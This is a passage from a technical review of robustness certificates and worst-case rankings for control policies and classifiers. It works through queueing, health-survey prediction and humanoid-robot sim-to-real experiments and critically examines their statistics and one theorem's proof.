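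The method requires known limits on how abruptly the true system, the model and the controller respond to small changes. The constant behind κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so long runs may permit only tiny updates.

In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, the margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within roughly two updates. It covered the model error in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Resetting the margin to the latest quantile at each update covered the error in 87.2% of runs, and calibrating only once covered it in 66.8%. The experiment shows that these two simpler methods lose their statistical guarantee, although all three methods kept every run free of collisions.

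For policies that choose actions at random, the same idea gives a limit in nats. The environment's part cancels out, so the divergence between runs of the new policy and the old one is the sum over steps of the divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the states the new policy visits. If each step's divergence is at most 0.001 nats, a 100-step run's is at most 0.1 nats. If the old policy's certified stability is higher than that, the new policy's average cost is also below the cost limit, as long as the environment hasn't changed.

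### A certificate for imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, and small mistakes can carry it into states the expert never visited. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) certify a limit on how far such a policy strays, measured as the average distance between the real system's state and the state on the expert's trajectory at the worst moment of the run. The limit is the sum of two parts.

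One part of the limit covers errors in copying the expert, and it shrinks roughly as ln(n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The training method matches both the expert's actions and how they change with the state, which makes small deviations less likely to grow. The other part, which more demonstrations don't reduce, covers model errors and random disturbances. A fast low-level controller predicts the next state, compares it with the measured one, and cancels the part of the difference that its inputs can affect.

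The engineer no longer has to state the shift in nats, but has to supply other numbers:

- limits on how fast the unknown forces and the noise can grow with the state
- a rate at which any two trajectories under the expert approach each other
- limits on how sharply the policies respond to the state

Gahlawat and colleagues also assume that the learned model is essentially exact on the demonstrations. They acknowledge that the combined limit holds relative to the starting states in the training set, not to the wider distribution those states came from.

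These assumptions are demanding, but an engineer may find them easier to check than a bound in nats. For example, a limit on wind force can come from weather records. The certificate also extends to costs if moving the state by one unit changes the cost per second by at most K. A certified distance of d then keeps the average cost of a T-second run within K × T × d of the expert's.

The experimental evidence is limited. In one simulated system with a four-dimensional state and 20 demonstrations, the copied policy became unstable when the researchers added model errors and noise. With the low-level controller, the gap stayed bounded over 100 test runs. The researchers don't compare the observed gap with the certified limit, so it is unclear how loose the limit is.

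### Beyond the average

A certified bound on the average cost only loosely limits the cost of a single run. If costs can't be negative and the average is certified to be below 20, runs with a cost of 2,000 or more may still happen up to 1% of the time. To certify against catastrophes, the analyst can give each run a cost of 1 if it contains one and 0 otherwise, then repeat the analysis. If 3,000 independent runs contain no catastrophe, the probability of one in the simulator is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But a shift of 0.1 nats, which can look small on the scale of average costs, can raise a probability of 0.1% to nearly 4%.

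The same method certifies a quantile if the analyst assigns a cost of 1 to every run above some level. For five certificates from the same runs to hold jointly with 95% confidence, each one needs 99% confidence.

Conditions missing from the simulator are harder to handle. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov version can account for them given upper bounds on how often they occur and how large R gets when they do, but simulated runs can't provide either bound. R may also leave out the harm that matters. If R counts only waiting time at a clinic, a patient who gives up and goes home untreated lowers R, so a policy that drives patients away could stay well within its certified limit.

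## Whether the rankings hold up in changed environments

By definition, any change in the environment that raises a policy's average cost to the limit is at least as large as the policy's stability, so no experiment can refute this guarantee. But users also want the measure to rank policies, including for shifts too large for any guarantee. The mathematics does not ensure that the policy with the higher stability will have the lower cost after such a shift, so this has to be tested.

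### Five changes to the queue

Namkoong and colleagues tested their ranking of three scheduling policies by changing the simulator's arrival and service rates in five ways. They ran each policy 100,000 times under each change. In the table, traffic intensity is again the arrival rate divided by the service rate. The figures for the changed environments are approximate because they were read from plots.

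| Change during the run | Highest traffic intensity of any job type | Average cost of the most expensive policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 2,346 |
| Arrival rates rise steadily | 0.5 | 15,000 |
| Arrival rates jump suddenly | 0.5 | 25,000 |
| Service rates fall steadily | 0.4 | 6,000 |
| Arrival rates rise and service rates fall | 0.8 | 60,000 |
| Arrival rates go up and down in cycles | 0.8 | 6,000 |

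Namkoong and colleagues report that the generalized cμ rule was much more robust than the deep Q-network. This order matches the stability ranking but reverses the ranking by average cost in the unchanged simulator. They present the costs only as plots and don't state in the text which policy did best under each shift.

The experiment tests the ranking but not the guarantee, because all five shifts are far larger than the cμ rule's stability of 0.212 nats. If arrivals were Poisson, doubling the arrival rate would be a shift of 0.39 nats for every job expected in the affected period, so one expected job would be enough to exceed 0.212. The study's arrivals aren't Poisson, but the size should be similar. When jobs take 1.6 times as long, as they do near the end of the third shift, each job adds about 0.13 nats. Under every shift, at least one policy also ended above the cost limit of 3,720.66.

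With 100,000 runs per policy, sampling error in the average costs is small. The test is weak because it makes so few independent comparisons. First-in-first-out ranks last on both average cost and stability, so the two rankings differ only in the order of the cμ rule and the Q-network. All five shifts test that same pair, and four of them put more load on the server.

More load favours the cμ rule for reasons unrelated to the stability measure. The rule is optimal in the limit of a very busy server, so a reader of the queueing literature would have predicted the same winner without the measure. An overloaded server also soon has queues long enough to trigger the Q-network policy's fallback rule, which is first-in-first-out. Much of the experiment may therefore have compared the cμ rule with this fallback, and a Q-network with a better one might have done well.

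To make the comparison fair, Namkoong and colleagues did not give the cμ rule the new service rates. This may have been only a small handicap, because if all three service rates fall by the same factor, the order of the rule's products stays the same and so do its decisions.

The costs in the table are also several times higher than 3,720.66, the limit at which Namkoong and colleagues computed stability. By the normal formula, the cμ rule's stability at an average cost of 15,000 would be about 11 nats, close to the plug-in estimator's ceiling of 11.5. The true value is probably lower because queueing costs are skewed, but an estimate at that cost would still depend on very few runs. So the study used the ranking at 3,720.66 to predict the order at much higher costs, where it may differ because stability curves can cross.

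### When the shift isn't the worst case

Namkoong and colleagues report the cμ rule's success without reservation in the December 2022 version of the paper. In the June 2024 version, they add that the metric is "no panacea" and may give little information about differences in performance when the real shift doesn't resemble the worst case. They don't say which of the five shifts prompted the remark.

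Cases where such a shift reverses the ranking are easy to construct. In one, a new policy G has the same average cost of 15 as policy E, from the earlier example where costs have independent parts for arrivals and job lengths.

| | Policy E | Policy G |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from arrivals | 8 | 6 |
| Standard deviation from job lengths | 6 | 9 |
| Stability at a limit of 20, in nats | 0.125 | 0.107 |
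| Average cost after arrivals worsen by 0.7 standard deviations | 20.6 | 19.2 |

Policy E is more stable than policy G, but only E breaks the limit when arrivals worsen, because more of its variation comes from arrivals. The shift is 0.245 nats, which is larger than either policy's stability, so neither was guaranteed to stay within the limit. G's worst case mostly involves longer jobs, which did not occur in this shift.

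Before using a ranking, an engineer can average arrivals and job lengths under the tilted weights to see whether each policy's worst case resembles the change they expect. If policy G's worst case is a day of long jobs but the engineer expects more arrivals, G's lower stability isn't a good reason to reject it.

### Predicting doctor visits after 2015

The paper's second test uses prediction models instead of control policies, but the changes it examines are real. Namkoong and colleagues took the position of an analyst in 2015 who uses a national health survey to predict whether a low-income person has visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They trained three kinds of classifier on 396 variables and checked them on data from 2016 to 2018. They measured stability only under shifts in a few core variables, such as working hours and hospital stays. The stability figures below come from the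 December 2022 version of the paper and use an error-rate limit of about 44%.

| Classifier | Error in 2015 | Stability in nats | Accuracy in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 | Fell sharply |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | Held steady |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | Held steady |

The measure correctly ranked LightGBM as the most fragile of the three models, although LightGBM had the lowest error in 2015. A random guess would also have picked the worst model a third of the time. The gaps between the models' scores did not match the later differences in their accuracy. LightGBM scored only 0.071 nats below the random forest, but their later accuracy differed greatly, while the random forest scored 0.256 nats below logistic regression and performed about as well.

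LightGBM failed because it relied heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, and the distribution of that variable changed a great deal after 2015. The analyst had included home visits in the list of core variables. Without them, the measure might have missed the problem.

In the June 2024 version, Namkoong and colleagues lead with a longer list of core variables and present the original list as an example of the method's limitations. LightGBM is the least stable model with the longer list too. However, they introduced the longer list after publishing the results for later years, so this isn't a second successful prediction.

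Part of LightGBM's collapse in accuracy also came from the cut-off for predicting a visit, which was a probability of 0.5 for all three models. Its predicted probabilities changed a lot between years, which can move many people across a fixed cut-off. Namkoong and colleagues therefore also computed the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person who visited a doctor higher than a random person who didn't. LightGBM still did worst, but all the plotted AUC values lie roughly between 0.65 and 0.77, while the accuracies range from about 0.2 to 0.85. Readjusting the cut-off each year might have avoided much of the loss of accuracy.

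### A humanoid robot outside the simulator

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested worst-case rankings on a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. As a walking policy trains with reinforcement learning, its average reward climbs and then fluctuates around a plateau, which leaves engineers with many saved versions that have similar rewards. Engineers usually try several on the robot and keep one that works.

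Khor and Weng trained policies in the Isaac Gym simulator with two random seeds and evaluated the saved versions in a second simulator, MuJoCo. They also ran the same policies on the robot and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

Khor and Weng's worst-case score differs from the stability measure in three respects. First, it fixes the size of the shift and finds the lowest average reward, so it is a version of the worst-case mean cost. Second, it reweights single moments of a run rather than whole runs. Third, their optimization limits the chi-square divergence, which is never smaller than the KL divergence, although they describe the limit k as a bound on KL divergence. At k = 2.5, it allows only shifts with a KL divergence of up to ln 3.5, or 1.25 nats.

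When k is small, the score is the average reward minus √k times its standard deviation. It therefore favours policies whose reward varies little from moment to moment. Khor and Weng report no comparison with a plain penalty on the standard deviation, so it's unclear whether the optimization adds anything.

### Thirteen policies on a level floor

In the first experiment, 13 policies had to make the robot step in place. The reward favoured an upright torso and penalized fast or extreme joint movements. Khor and Weng compared the real ranking with four predictions.

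| Basis of the predicted ranking | Rank correlation with the real robot |
|---|---|
| Reward during training | Negative |
| Average reward in MuJoCo | Below 0.25 |
| Average reward in MuJoCo against a trained attacker | Below 0.25 |
| Worst-case average reward, best k | 0.55 |

The attacker is a second learned policy that pushes the robot's joints and limbs to make it fail. The attacker test did slightly worse than plain simulation, which is evidence against assuming that a policy that survives hostile tests will also do well in milder real conditions.

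The correlation of 0.55 is promising but imprecise. With 13 policies, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.85, and the interval for a correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. A random ranking would reach 0.55 about 3% of the time if k were fixed in advance. Khor and Weng instead tried a range of values and chose the one whose predictions best matched the real ranking, 2.5, so the probability of reaching 0.55 by chance is higher than 3%. They report that the worst-case score did at least as well as the other predictions at every value they tried, but scores at neighbouring values of k are very similar, so this adds less support than it seems to.

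The 13 policies are also saved versions from only two training runs on one type of robot. Versions saved close together may behave in mostly the same way. The interval above assumes all 13 are independent, so it is probably too narrow.

### Five policies on foam and baseballs

For the second experiment, Khor and Weng covered the floor with foam pads, baseballs and frisbees and tested five other policies. In the simulator, they applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the robot's ankles and feet instead of modeling these objects.

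With the original reward, the disturbed simulation already ranked all five policies correctly, so the worst-case score, which gave the same ranking, could not improve on it. Khor and Weng then switched to a reward based only on the torso's orientation and rotation, for which the simulated and real rankings differed.

| Simulation used | Correlation of its average reward | Correlation of its worst-case reward |
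|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Disturbed | −0.3 | Always positive, up to 0.9 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because five policies have only 120 possible orders. A random order has a 34% chance of a correlation of at least 0.3 and a 4% chance of one of at least 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 means the ranking was correct except for one swap between neighbours.

The choice of reward also biases the comparison. Khor and Weng looked at the second reward because they wanted a case where simulation and reality disagreed. Even a random ranking, with an expected correlation of zero, would on average look better there than direct simulation, which had a correlation of −0.3.

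It is also hard to explain why the worst-case score helped. Khor and Weng acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily bring the simulated distribution closer to the real one, which would be one explanation. They argue from recordings of a hip joint that the undisturbed simulation resembles the disturbed real robot more closely than the disturbed simulation does. Yet the worst-case score did better when they computed it from the disturbed simulation.

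### The theorem behind the robot experiments

Khor and Weng also offer a theorem to explain their results. It states that for every k, the worst-case score is at least as likely as the simulated average to rank two policies correctly, however inaccurate the simulator is. If this were true, small samples would matter much less. The proof has three steps:

1. Reweighting towards low rewards reduces the variance of the reward.
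2. A bound on the gap between the real average and a simulated one is proportional to the simulated standard deviation, so the worst-case average is closer to the real average.
3. Smaller errors make the difference between two policies' scores less variable, and therefore more likely to have the correct sign.

The first step does not hold for rare failures, which safety engineers worry about most. Suppose the reward is 0 in a failure and 1 otherwise, and failures have a probability of 1% in the simulator. The variance of the reward is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. At k = 2.5, the probability of failure rises to 16.7% in the worst case, and the variance becomes 0.167 × 0.833 = 0.139, about 14 times as large.

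A slight exponential tilt towards low rewards increases the variance when rewards are skewed towards low values and reduces it when they are skewed towards high values. For normally distributed rewards, it leaves the variance unchanged. The proof assumes an exponential tilt, but limiting the chi-square divergence leads to different weights.

The second step is wrong because reducing a bound on the error doesn't necessarily reduce the error. The bound can fall from 10 to 5 while the error rises from 1 to 4. The step must fail when the simulator is exactly right, because the simulated average then has no error and any reweighting that lowers the average makes it less accurate. The constant in the bound also depends on how far the real distribution is from the one used for the prediction, so changing the weights can increase the constant.

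The third step would not follow even if the first two were correct. The theorem assumes that the real and simulated distributions are fixed but unknown, so the probability of ranking two policies correctly is undefined unless the theorem also specifies what is random. In addition, less variation in the difference between the policies' scores makes a correct ranking more likely only if that difference is centred on the correct side of zero, and less likely if it is centred on the wrong side.

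The conclusion is also false. If the real environment matches the simulator exactly, the simulated averages correctly rank policy C from the earlier example above policy D. But the worst-case mean cost ranks D first for every KL limit above 0.5 nats and for the chi-square limit of 2.5 that worked best on the robot.

The evidence for worst-case rankings is therefore only experimental. The rankings should help when policies with more variable rewards in simulation also lose more reward in the real world. This is plausible for a walking robot, since a policy that wobbles in simulation may be close to falling, and a slightly different floor could tip it over. But an engineer has to check whether the pattern holds for a given machine, because rewards can also vary for reasons that don't get worse in the real world.

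### Designing a more informative test

Many robot benchmarks can't test the stability measure because they record only success or failure. If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, and the simulated failure rate is p, the stability at a limit y is

I_y = y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

The stability measure falls as the failure rate p rises towards the limit y, so at any limit above the policies' failure rates, it ranks them exactly as their success rates do. In the LIBERO-MOR tests, AVA-VLA failed slightly less often than CogACT without disturbance but more often with it. At a limit of 30%, the measure gives AVA-VLA a stability of 0.32 nats and CogACT 0.28, which is the wrong order under disturbance, and no other choice of limit would correct it.

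A useful test therefore needs graded costs, such as energy use or how far a robot's torso leans. It should also compare the stability measure with simple alternatives. If the average cost plus one standard deviation predicts the real ranking equally well, engineers can use that instead.

The researchers should fix the cost limit, or the size of the shift, before they see any results from the changed environment. Khor and Weng could have run a partial check with their data by choosing k using the 13 policies on the level floor and then applying it unchanged to the five on the uneven floor. They highlight different values of k for the two experiments, 2.5 and 6.

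The number of policies matters more than the number of simulated runs. If the true rank correlation is 0.55, a test with 13 independent policies has only about a 50% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Reaching 80% takes about 24 policies. Showing that one method predicts better than another usually takes many more, since the difference between two correlations is smaller than either.

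Measurement error on the real robot also limits what a test can show. Khor and Weng repeated their runs until they knew the average reward to within a set percentage, 3% in the disturbed experiment. If two policies' real rewards differ by less than that, their true order is uncertain, and even a perfect prediction could appear wrong.

Rank correlation may not measure what engineers need, since most deploy only one policy. A ranking can have a correlation of 0.9 with the five real results and still put the second-best policy first. Researchers could report how much real performance an engineer would lose by deploying the policy each method ranks first instead of the one that turned out best.
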